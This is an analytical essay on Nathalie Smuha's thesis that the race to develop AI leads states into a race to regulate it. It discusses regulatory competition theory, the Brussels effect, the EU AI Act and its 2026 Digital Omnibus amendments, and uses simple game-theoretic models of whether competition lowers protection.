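# Smuha's thesis: from a race to AI to a race to AI regulation

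## What the article asks, and the ideas it builds on

Governments were already competing to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) sooner and more successfully than one another when the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) published *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology. She calls this contest the race to AI and argues that it sets off a second one, the race to AI regulation, in which states compete to set the rules for AI.

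The race to AI was easy to document by then. China's 2017 national plan aimed for world leadership, the EU's 2018 strategy aimed to "lead the way", and the American strategy of 2019 aimed to speed up the country's leadership. Smuha notes that every country also claimed to be ahead already in something, such as talent, research, start-ups or investment. Trust links this race to regulation. AI systems can discriminate, invade privacy, manipulate people or injure them. As these risks become more visible, more people ask governments for protection. Rules that provide protection and legal certainty might make customers more willing to use AI, and wider use would improve the country's position in the race. A government that regulates early might benefit further if others later copy its rules.

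Smuha presented versions of the paper at Kyushu University in November 2019 and at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in September 2020, and last checked her web sources on 2 November 2020. By then, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had announced that it would propose a law on AI in early 2021, but no text existed. Most of the AI-specific rules she could observe were voluntary ethics guidelines. In a 2023 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, she wrote that soft law (rules without binding force) had mainly driven the race at the time, and that the stakes had since changed significantly.

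Smuha had also coordinated the European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to her author's note in an earlier paper on the group's guidelines. She did this at DG Connect, the Commission's digital department. The University of Toronto's *Nathalie A. Smuha* profile, from the law faculty where she now teaches, confirms the role. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and, as Sabine Köszegi reports, appointed 52 experts to it. The article takes its central concept from the group and cites its recommendations several times, so Smuha is drawing on work she helped to organise.

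### Towns, residents and rules

Regulatory competition means that states adjust their rules to attract or keep companies, people and capital. Smuha traces the concept to the American economist Charles Tiebout, who wrote about the services and taxes of towns. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, started from a puzzle about public goods such as policing. If a government asks residents how much policing they want and taxes them accordingly, a rational resident will understate the amount and hope to enjoy the service anyway. The government therefore can't gauge demand the way a shop can from its sales.

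Tiebout's answer was that, at the local level, people give the signal by moving house. A family with children might pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. In one of his examples, lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, so taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who care little for beaches must weigh the extra tax against the cost of moving. If, to use invented figures, the tax rise costs a family $300 a year and moving costs $2,000, a family that never swims gains by leaving if it expects to stay in its new town for at least seven years. If enough families leave, the country ends up using fewer lifeguards, even though nobody voted on it.

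The model depends on strong assumptions. Residents know what each town offers and can move freely, there are many towns to choose from, nobody has to live near a job (Tiebout assumes everyone lives on dividends), and no town's policies help or harm its neighbours. Tiebout relaxed some of these himself. He wrote that the more it costs to move, the further the result falls from the ideal, and that where bad policing in one town harms the next, some form of joint government may be better.

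Smuha applies Tiebout's idea to AI, with companies, workers and capital in place of residents, and rules in place of schools and beaches. If governments try different rules and companies choose among them, trial and error may uncover the best ones. But Tiebout's towns have more or less fixed packages of services and taxes, and he stressed that they do not adapt to what residents want. Instead, residents move to the towns that suit them. The towns compete only by keeping costs down and, when they are too small, by seeking newcomers. The 1956 model therefore lacks something a regulatory race requires, which is governments that change their rules in response to their rivals' rules.

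Such a race could go in either direction. Smuha calls it a "race to the bottom" when the pursuit of adoption and innovation leads governments to leave people unprotected from AI's risks, and a "race to the top" when it ends in appropriate protection that keeps the technology's benefits. She concedes that "top" and "bottom" are rarely objective, since they depend on a country's values, constitution and legal culture. For example, two governments could pass opposite rules on police use of face recognition, and each could sincerely believe it was moving towards the top. Her definitions settle this by stipulation and rely heavily on the word "appropriate".

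Regulatory convergence means that different states' rules become more similar, whether because the states agree to this or because they imitate each other. Smuha calls it the counterpart of regulatory competition, but the two can occur together, since states that undercut one another may well end up with similarly weak rules.

Smuha leaves what she calls "competition by regulation" out of the study. This is when states use rules as an economic weapon against other states, through tariffs, bans on foreign suppliers, duties to buy from domestic firms or blocks on data transfers. Her example is the trade war between the United States and China, including the American measures against the Chinese company Huawei. States engaged in it try to put others at a disadvantage, rather than to make themselves attractive as they do in regulatory competition. In practice, one law can do both. For example,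 Smuha suspects that a Chinese draft law limiting transfers of personal data abroad served partly as cover for protectionism.

### What counts as regulation

Smuha defines regulation very broadly, as any means of intentionally influencing or constraining how people, groups or companies behave. Law is only one such means. She borrows a scheme from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, distinguished four constraints on behaviour:

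- **Law** threatens punishment by the state, for instance for driving above 55 miles an hour.
- **Social norms** also threaten punishment, but a community metes it out, as when people frown on a racist joke.
- **The market** constrains through prices.
- **Architecture** is the built and natural world, where a wall stops a snoop. Online it is software and hardware, so that a password prompt keeps strangers out.

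The four interact, so the design of a place can determine how well a law works there. In the 1990s, a ban on selling pornography to minors was much easier to apply in a shop than online, because a shopkeeper could see that a customer was a child and a website's operator could not.

Governments can use all four to protect or to enable. Smuha classes transparency duties for AI developers and guidelines on ethical use as protective regulation, and subsidies, tax rebates and fast-track visas for AI workers as enabling regulation. The same measure can do both. Within law, governments can also repeal or revise statutes, and choose whether rules prescribe an outcome or a procedure.

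On this view, a government that decides not to legislate is also regulating, because it chooses to leave the matter to the market, social norms and developers' design decisions. Smuha still held this view in May 2026, when the closing slide of a talk, *AI Governance* (Smuha, 2026), read "Not choosing is also a choice!" It seems right that abstention has consequences for which a government should answer. But such a broad definition makes the thesis hard to refute. If passing a strict law, repealing it and deliberately not writing it are all regulation, then nearly anything a government does about AI could count as a move in the race. The thesis is testable only when it concerns governments that write rules and want others to follow them, and most of Smuha's evidence is about such governments.

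### Four obstacles, and a narrower subject

Before she turns to competition, Smuha names four reasons why AI is hard to regulate at all.

AI has no agreed definition. People stop calling a technique "intelligent" once they are used to it, so the boundary keeps moving. A government that boasts of its AI spending can count more things as AI. The problem is worse for a law that carries penalties, since companies need to know whether it applies to them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since revised its definition, in November 2023, as Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* recounts. The European Commission also later had to issue guidelines on what the EU's eventual law means by an AI system.

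AI is also one tool among many, so if a strict law covers only AI, a company can still cause the same harm with other software. This is an argument for technology-neutral rules, which specify the harm or the right at stake and apply whatever the technique. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, protects personal data whether a person, a simple program or an AI system handles them. Smuha accepts that a special law could make sense where the risk comes from distinctive features of AI, such as unpredictable behaviour in systems that learn, or decisions that even experts cannot trace. She leaves open whether these features are new.

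AI systems also vary in their uses and techniques. A system that predicts crime for the police raises different problems from one that runs a process in a car factory, and a program that follows hand-written rules differs from one that uses deep learning (training large neural networks on data). A single regulatory measure for all of them would probably be irrelevant in some settings and harmful in others.

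Finally, many fields of law already apply to AI and make it easier or harder to build and sell, including tax, liability, data protection, intellectual property, competition, health, procurement and consumer law. This obstacle directly affects regulatory competition, because governments can compete through any of these fields, and a change in one may disrupt another. In the 2026 talk, Smuha kept the other three obstacles and added two: the law's target is unclear (the product, its developers, its users or its results), and the technology keeps changing while legislators work.

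Smuha accepts that a proper study of regulatory competition for AI would cover the whole legal framework, but for lack of space she limits hers to rules that aim directly at trustworthy AI. The expert group defined this in 2019 as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and the European Commission counts seven key requirements in the group's guidelines. Smuha says the concept includes transparency, accountability, privacy and non-discrimination, among other things. She chose to focus on such requirements because they affect companies quite directly. A binding requirement can keep a product off a market, and even a voluntary one can determine whether a product sells if customers refuse systems they do not trust.

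Critics had objected to the term itself. Some held that trust belongs only between human beings, others that trusting means delegating without supervision, which nobody should do with AI. Smuha replies that the requirements matter more than the label, and that they concern the people who build and use the systems. This reply seems adequate. The narrowing has another drawback, which she does not discuss. It excludes tax breaks, subsidies and visas, the tools governments use most openly to attract companies and workers. Competition in Tiebout's sense is probably hardest to find in the part of AI policy that remains.

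### The three questions

After narrowing her subject, Smuha asks whether regulatory competition for AI is possible, whether it is happening and whether it is desirable. On the first question, she doubts that the world meets the five conditions that the literature sets for a good outcome, and she finds no empirical evidence to settle the question. She says that states are competing to lead in setting the rules, while the rules slowly converge. She prefers a mix of competition and cooperation to either one alone.

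Smuha can doubt that the conditions for regulatory competition hold and still say that states are racing, because the two claims concern different contests. In the kind Tiebout described, towns offer packages and residents move. In the race to AI regulation, a government wants other governments to adopt its rules, and it can succeed even if no company relocates. Smuha uses the language of regulatory competition for both, so it helps to ask which contest each piece of evidence is evidence of.

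### The EU's AI Act

The law that the Commission had announced when Smuha finished the article is now the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, since 2 December 2026. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and credit scoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in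 products that already fall under EU safety law now start on 2 August 2028, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* notes. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter, based on what the models can do. The Council and the European Parliament added this chapter to the 2021 proposal during negotiations, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records.

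## Why a state might gain by regulating AI first

European politicians hoped that an AI law would repeat the success of the GDPR. In June 2019 Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, said that the next Commission should deliver a similar regulation for AI. Smuha, who quotes Merkel, explains such ambitions by first-mover advantage, a business term for what a company gains by launching a product or securing resources before its rivals. She carries the idea over to governments. Set out in steps, her argument is:

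1. Trust in AI has economic value, so protective rules can help a country compete.
2. Country A adopts new requirements first, and its companies learn to meet them.
3. Companies from country B that want to sell in A must meet them too.
4. These exporters now carry a cost that B's purely domestic companies do not, so they lobby B's government for similar rules.
5. B adopts the rules as a "rule-taker". Its domestic companies still have to catch up, while A's companies have already absorbed the cost.

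In a footnote, Smuha adds that the regulating state's market must be large and open to foreign trade, and she credits part of the GDPR's success to Europe meeting both conditions. Most countries don't. If a small state imposes expensive rules, foreign companies can stay out of its market, and then they have no reason to adopt the rules at home.

### What trust is worth

Smuha bases the claim that trust is profitable on a 2019 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, which reported that consumers are more loyal to companies that ensure ethical AI and more willing to spend money with them. Capgemini advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in this result, and what people say they would pay for often differs from what they buy. Smuha also cites an objection by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who wrote in 2019 that consumers do not want to buy an "ethical" smart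 toaster.

Castro is probably right about toasters, but the objection is weaker for a bank that buys credit-scoring software, because the bank has to answer to its customers and the courts if the software discriminates. In many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, the buyer is likewise a business or a public body.

But even if buyers pay more for trustworthy AI, the extra money need not go to country A's companies. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that customers may take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy. An American company that complies can offer customers the same sign as a French one. Country A might still benefit because its people and businesses use AI more, whoever makes it, but that would not by itself give its own AI companies a lead.

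*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model to examine whether rules produce trust in the first place. The model has three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, creators decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each population tend to copy choices that bring others higher payoffs. A creator gains by complying only when $uxz > c$, where $u$ is the punishment for unsafe AI, $x$ the share of users who trust AI, $z$ the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and $c$ the cost of making the system safe. As an invented example, if the punishment is 8, half the users trust AI and half the regulators enforce the rules, the expected punishment is 2, so a creator gains by complying only if safety costs less than 2.

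The difficulty is that regulators in the basic model receive funding whenever people adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything, so each does better by saving the expense of enforcement. Users then rarely come to trust AI, however severe the punishment is. Alalawi and colleagues found two remedies. Governments can reward regulators who catch unsafe creators, which produces some trust if the AI is not too risky for users. Or users can look at a regulator's record and refuse to trust AI under a lax regulator, which works if enforcement is not too expensive.

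The model doesn't include competing countries, so it can't show whether a state gains by regulating first. It does suggest that an early law brings little trust until people can see a regulator enforcing it. The EU has only just started on enforcement. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers over them in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

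### Who would lobby for the same rules

The claim that foreign companies must comply is the strongest part of the argument, because a state controls access to its own market. The AI Act also applies to foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, adds that the Act can affect companies outside its legal scope. For instance, a European customer may write audit clauses into a contract or buy only from suppliers who can document how they govern their AI.

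The lobbying step is much weaker. Suppose that company X, from country B, exports to A and has paid an illustrative one-off cost of 5 to meet A's rules. Its local rival Y sells only in B and has paid nothing. If X sells one version everywhere, extending A's rules to B would cost Y 5 and X nothing, so X has a reason to lobby for the rules but Y has a reason to oppose them.

Now suppose that X can sell a cheaper version in B, without the features that A requires. X then no longer has a motive to lobby, because it competes with Y on equal terms at home and would have to give up the cheaper version if B adopted A's rules. X could also leave A altogether, and will if it expects to earn less than 5 there.

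A one-off cost does not raise the cost of X's later sales, so the lobbying would benefit X by burdening Y. X has a continuing handicap only if the rules also bring running costs, such as record-keeping and human oversight, and X bears these costs on its sales in B too.

*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that export AI to the EU will probably lobby their own government for the same standards, which is the behaviour Smuha describes. Nobody has yet observed them doing so. Smuha notes that Microsoft and IBM had called for binding rules on AI. They did so before the EU had proposed any, so the burden of complying with EU law can't have been their reason.

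A's rules can also influence B's law in two other ways. Alex Engler, writing for the American think tank Brookings in 2022, argued that multinational companies oppose foreign rules that conflict with processes they have already standardised. A company with this motive would prefer EU-style rules in B to different ones, but it might be just as happy with none. The second way requires no lobbying by exporters. As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, if many of B's companies already follow A's rules, copying those rules adds less to their burden, which makes copying a more attractive option for B's government.

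B's companies may also press A to weaken its rules. If X does this before it has paid to comply, it can avoid the whole compliance cost of 5. Y has no reason to object to this, though it would if X lobbied at home for stricter rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that some saw pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration as part of the reason for the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

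Vietnam's experience counts somewhat against Smuha's argument. Its AI law, which resembles the EU's, took effect on 1 March 2026. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, reports that two days earlier a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium. These companies all sell in Europe, so on Smuha's reasoning one might expect them to welcome a law that puts similar costs on local rivals. The evidence is limited, because the EU's own high-risk duties did not yet apply and the companies may not have paid for compliance. They were also foreign suppliers in Vietnam, whereas Smuha's exporters lobby their home government.

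### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad through market forces. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, and de jure when other states enact similar laws. Smuha uses the term only when citing Bradford's book. Her argument ends with country B passing a law, so it mainly describes the de jure effect. But the example of X and Y shows that her argument also depends on the de facto effect, because exporters have a reason to lobby only if they sell the compliant version at home.

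Siegmann and Anderljung adapt Bradford's account into five conditions that make companies more likely to sell EU-compliant AI elsewhere:

- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' on at least some points. Otherwise they would have nothing to change abroad.
- The EU has the expertise and the powers to write workable rules and enforce them.
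- Demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers do not go elsewhere when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Making two versions is expensive. Developers might, for instance, have to split a product early in its development and then maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

Smuha's proviso roughly covers the first of these. She does not discuss the last, which matters most for her argument because it determines whether X sells one version or two.

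The GDPR is the model case for regulating first. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* recounts that many websites around the world adopted the EU's consent requests for all their visitors. Many countries then passed similar laws, partly because multinationals did not want rules that clashed with their new routines. According to Smuha, some governments also passed these laws because they cared about privacy, and some because they wanted their companies to be able to serve Europe's consumers. The Commission also allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose data protection it judges adequate.

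That last arrangement gives a foreign government a direct reward for adopting EU-like rules, even if no exporter lobbies for them. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, since a Brazilian company's high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements regardless of Brazilian law. The GDPR's success abroad is therefore a weaker guide to the AI Act's prospects than politicians assumed in 2019.

Critics have also charged that the GDPR harmed European competitiveness and left Europe even further behind China and the United States in AI. Smuha reports this charge and replies that the GDPR nevertheless became one of Europe's most successful regulatory exports. Her reply does not answer the charge, because a rule can spread around the world while the companies that first had to follow it become less competitive. The GDPR is good evidence that other states will copy an early rule, but it does not support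 the last step of her argument, that the early state's companies profit.

### Two forecasts for the AI Act

Both forecasts date from 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the law. They cited an estimate that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and expected companies to apply the rules worldwide for only some of these systems. In the Brookings paper, Engler expected a more limited effect. The two forecasts agree on much of the detail because both depend on the cost of keeping a separate EU version.

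| Kind of AI | Siegmann and Anderljung | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Worldwide effect particularly likely for medical devices | Worldwide effect likely, because separate production lines are expensive |
| Hiring and worker management | Likely for some systems | Likely on international platforms such as LinkedIn, unlikely for software built on local data |
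| Credit scoring | Less likely, because markets are regional | Depends on whether the system belongs to an international platform |
| Notices that a user is talking to a chatbot | Modest chance | Likely on websites, less certain in phone apps |

Engler's contrast between factories and software explains most of the last column. A manufacturer of robotic arms saves money by running one production line to one standard. A developer of hiring software already builds different models for different jobs and languages, so it can follow the EU's rules for its European models and skip expensive requirements, such as human oversight, for the others. LinkedIn is harder to divide because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users.

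Engler also doubted that the EU would write the rules alone, even for products. The Act leaves technical detail to European standards organisations, which work closely with international ones. Foreign companies and governments can influence both. If B's companies help write A's standards, "rule-taker" is a poor description of B.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that states with a lot of EU trade were the most likely to follow the EU with their own legislation, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. They also cited two estimates of compliance costs. The Commission's impact assessment put them at 6–10% of the investment in developing a high-risk system, and a study the Commission had ordered put them at up to 17%. Companies would pay much of this only once. The head start Smuha describes for A's companies would then consist largely of having paid these costs earlier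 than their rivals, whose costs may be lower if standards and experienced advisers exist by then.

### Laws outside the EU

By late 2026 other states had followed the EU only in part. Vietnam's law is the clearest case of imitation. Like the AI Act, it sorts systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones, and Kashyap credits the EU with pioneering laws of this type. South Korea also has a general law, the AI Basic Act. *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes it as a bold first step that could also slow AI development. The EU's law had been in force since August 2024, so South Korea's was not the world's first. A later law does not by itself show European influence, because governments can respond to the same risks independently.

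Brazil has not yet passed its AI bill. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed a vote on the bill until the Chamber and the Senate could agree (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). It was still before the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

The United States has no national AI law, and the White House wants light national standards. Chee (2026) notes in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that Colorado enacted AI rules and then limited them. This fits the forecast that Americans would be slow to copy the EU. China has taken its own approach, with separate regulations on matters such as the legality of data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the protection of minors, while Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules. In *Global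 AI Law and Policy Tracker*, a survey last updated in October 2026, Jones (2023) finds no standard approach among states.

This record is modest compared with the GDPR's. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that the effect's strength "is not as apparent" as it was when the EU was regulating online shops and social media. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) proposes a different theory of the AI Act's influence abroad.

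### Whether companies apply EU rules worldwide

The best figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's review of disclosures by 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *Brussels Effect*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, and that American companies are the largest national group among them. The foundation takes this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

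The 47% is a share of a small group, since only 13% of the companies have any formal framework for governing AI and 53% of those cite the Act. Together, these percentages imply that roughly 100 companies outside the EU, or about 3% of the sample, cite it. Citing the Act also doesn't mean that a company follows it everywhere it operates. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes companies' voluntary adoption of EU rules from the Act's direct legal application to companies abroad, but the foundation's count includes both. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany may cite the Act only because it has to comply there.

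Hajdari also reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's AI Code of Practice to keep their access to the European market. This supports the claim that a large market can make foreign companies comply, but it does not show what they do elsewhere.

There are also signs of the opposite behaviour. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* says that American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services or making separate versions for Europe, though it names no examples. Its author expects the AI Act to have more influence abroad, because fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover and companies may find separate systems of AI governance too complex. The size of the fines is a weak reason, since it gives companies a strong motive to comply in Europe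 but does not make it cheaper to use the European version elsewhere.

### Whether European companies gained

The last step of Smuha's argument is that A's companies will be ahead. The foundation's data allow a limited test, since they cover companies from inside and outside the EU that cite the Act. According to Hajdari, non-EU companies do better on basics such as a clear AI plan, board oversight and openness about data. EU companies do better on training, with 49.4% offering courses in new skills or AI literacy, compared with 40.6% of non-EU companies. The non-EU group includes many large technology companies, which probably have more lawyers and compliance staff than the average European company, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of EU law. Still, it gives little support to the idea that European companies are ahead, and it does not measure sales or market share, where a commercial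 advantage would show.

The reason may lie in the argument itself. Companies in state B that export to state A must meet A's rules on the same day as A's own companies. Any head start for A's companies is therefore only over companies like Y, which sell only in B, and it can help only when they compete with Y there. Until B adopts the rules, Y has lower costs.

The EU has also given up some of its head start. Vietnam's law gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, so its deadlines fall in March and September 2027. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, start in December 2027. Banks in Vietnam may therefore have to meet EU-style requirements three months before banks in the EU.

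## Whether competition lowers protection

The EU postponed its strictest AI duties before any company had to follow them, partly to support competitiveness. In 2021, Smuha asked whether competition would push governments in this direction. She starts from five conditions that must hold for a race to the top to produce the best rules.

### The five conditions

Competition between regulators requires the power to make rules to be decentralised. Smuha found that it was, because no international body had imposed binding AI rules on countries when she wrote. Countries still write their own AI laws, but the EU has centralised some of this power and the United States may soon do so. The AI Act applies in all 27 EU member states, so they can no longer offer companies different rules on the matters it covers. The US government is trying to stop its states from regulating AI.

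Information about how well different rules work must be free and transparent. Smuha accepts that it is available in theory but finds it opaque in practice, because many areas of law interact. Companies and governments that can pay specialist lawyers have an advantage. International inventories of AI policies, such as the OECD's, help somewhat, but they can't include results that don't exist yet, such as those of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which do not yet apply. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply are also late. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.

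Governments must also be able to change course quickly when they find a better rule. Smuha thinks states are less agile than Tiebout's towns, especially in the EU, where 27 members have to cooperate. She adds that an executive or an agency can usually act faster than a legislature, and that democracy may justify the slower pace. The EU took about three years to agree on the AI Act, but later amended it in just over seven months. However, the amendment postponed duties whose effects nobody had observed, so it isn't an example of a government finding a better rule and switching to it.

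The fourth condition is that companies, workers and capital can move cheaply between jurisdictions. Smuha doubts that they can. Makers of products with built-in AI often depend on large factories, and other AI companies need huge energy infrastructure. Company law can make it hard to move a legal seat, and many countries are tightening immigration rules. Moving also often fails to free a company from the rules it wants to avoid, though Smuha does not raise this point here. The AI Act binds foreign sellers too, so a company that relocates from Paris to Toronto must still comply if it wants to keep its customers in Paris.

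Finally, one state's rules must not have large effects on other states. Smuha reasons that a state that leaves AI unregulated usually harms its own people, which gives it a reason to regulate, and that regulation also benefits foreigners. But she notes that a state may see no need to regulate a system built only for export, such as a tool for meddling in foreign elections or for cyberattacks. It may not consider a consequence harmful, for example, if it places little value on individual privacy. Or it may overlook harms that are hard to see or slow to appear, such as damage to the environment or to culture.

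The export exception also applies to states with strict rules at home. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine rights groups complain that companies still export AI systems that the Act prohibits within the EU.

Smuha doubts that the conditions hold, but only tentatively, because nobody had good evidence on questions such as how hard it is to switch jurisdictions or how far harm spreads across borders.

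### How protection can fall when nobody moves

Smuha then supposes that the conditions hold, and reports a fear that profit and pressure from industry would lead states to adopt as few rules as possible. Her reasoning has a gap, because high moving costs should slow a race to the bottom as well as a race to the top. A government has little reason to cut protection for companies that can't leave.

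Yet protection can fall without any company moving. Even if moving an existing data centre is expensive, a company can still build its next one in another country, so a government may cut rules to win future investment. It may also act on a mistaken fear of losing investment, since companies have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave. Or another state may threaten tariffs unless the rules change. Smuha classes such threats as competition by regulation and sets them aside, so her analysis omits one way in which rivalry between states can weaken protection.

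A game between two states illustrates the mechanism. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each government expects to do overall. State A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B protects | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B protects, and 2 instead of 1 if B is lax. The same is true for B. Both therefore end up lax and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both protected. This can happen without any company relocating, as long as each government expects to do better by being lax.

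Smuha was cautiously optimistic in 2021 because she thought trust changed the payoffs. She wrote that the feared race to the bottom had not "fully materialised", since governments and companies increasingly believed that unprotected customers would reject AI or turn against it. In the game, this adds a trust premium $t$ to the payoff of any state that protects. A protective state then earns $3 + t$ against a protective rival and $1 + t$ against a lax one, while a lax state still earns 4 and 2. Protecting therefore gives the higher payoff in both cases once $t > 1$.

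This result depends on who receives the premium. The EU hoped that ethical AI would give its companies an advantage over others, which suggests a reward for being more trustworthy than one's rivals. If a protective state earns $t$ only when the other state is lax, a large premium makes protection the better choice against a lax rival. Against a protective rival, however, a state still does better by being lax, with a payoff of 4 rather than 3. Only one of the two states would then protect its people.

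Tariff threats further raise the premium a state needs for protection to be the better choice. If a protective state would lose $p$ from tariffs, it does better to keep protection only when $t > 1 + p$. A state with a premium of 1.5 that faces a loss of 1 would give in. The premium may also come late, because in the model by Alalawi and colleagues people learn to trust AI by looking at a regulator's record. A government that postpones enforcement would therefore also delay this benefit.

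### Whether laxity pays

The payoff of 4 assumes that a state gains by being lax while its rival protects people. Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief expect a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security, and Abiri rejects all three claims.

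Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by cutting rules would be brief. On innovation, the article argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help companies, and it credits environmental standards with creating the car makers Tesla and BYD. On security, Abiri expects deregulation to help adversaries spread disinformation in the near term, to put bioweapons within more people's reach in the medium term, and, in the long term, to lead states to deploy AI systems they cannot control.

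If lax rules bring only a brief lead and little extra speed, the payoff of 4 shrinks, and so does the temptation to relax them. The evidence for this is rather thin. As Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. And one country's models catching up with another's is weak evidence about investment and jobs, which governments also want.

The security argument affects the game differently. Suppose that dangerous capabilities spread across borders, so that B's laxity lowers A's payoff by 1. A loses that 1 either way, so against a lax B it now gets 0 by protecting its own people and 1 by being lax, and it still does better by being lax. Only the danger that A's own laxity creates for A gives it a reason to protect. Danger that crosses borders makes mutual laxity worse but gives neither state a reason to stop alone, so it is a better argument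 for an agreement between states than for restraint by one of them.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU is the best test of Smuha's optimism because it had bet most openly on trust. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) records final adoption on 29 June.

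Its main change was to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, and the analysis by EDRi describe further changes:

- Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act. The Commission may instead add AI requirements under the separate law on machinery.
- Where other product laws, such as those on medical devices or toys, contain similar AI requirements, the EU can limit the Act's application.
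- Companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million get some of the privileges of small firms, such as simpler technical documentation.
- A provider that works in a high-risk field but judges its own system not to be high-risk must still enter it in a public database. It no longer has to publish its reasons or the countries where it sells the system.
- The Act gained its ninth ban, on AI-generated sexual images. Agence Europe links the part on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

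The delay may have effects beyond December 2027. EDRi warns that systems already on the market before then may avoid the full duties unless their makers modify them substantially, which gives companies a reason to launch early. But legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to abolish the database duty for providers that exempt themselves. They also kept the assessments of effects on fundamental rights, which companies had lobbied to remove or replace.

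### Why the EU changed course

European Parliament Research names missing standards and the slow set-up of national authorities as reasons for the Omnibus. In its press release, the Council stresses competitiveness and cites reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. The missing standards are a good reason for a delay, since a company can't easily show that it meets requirements nobody has spelled out, but they do not explain why the EU exempted machinery.

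Lobbying explains more of that. Five weeks before the proposal, the European AI Forum (2025) published a position paper arguing that EU law was holding back European AI companies. Later, according to EDRi, industry and the German government pressed hard for the machinery exemption, which became the central dispute of the final negotiations. Smuha had described companies with large factories as especially costly to move. Machinery makers fit that description, and they won the exemption without relocating.

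The influence of the United States is harder to establish. In *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, Fattahi (2025) attributes the proposal to American pressure and Chinese competition, and notes a sixfold gap in investment between the EU and the United States in 2024. Holland & Knight reported that some saw American pressure behind the delay. But EU leaders had already called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office.

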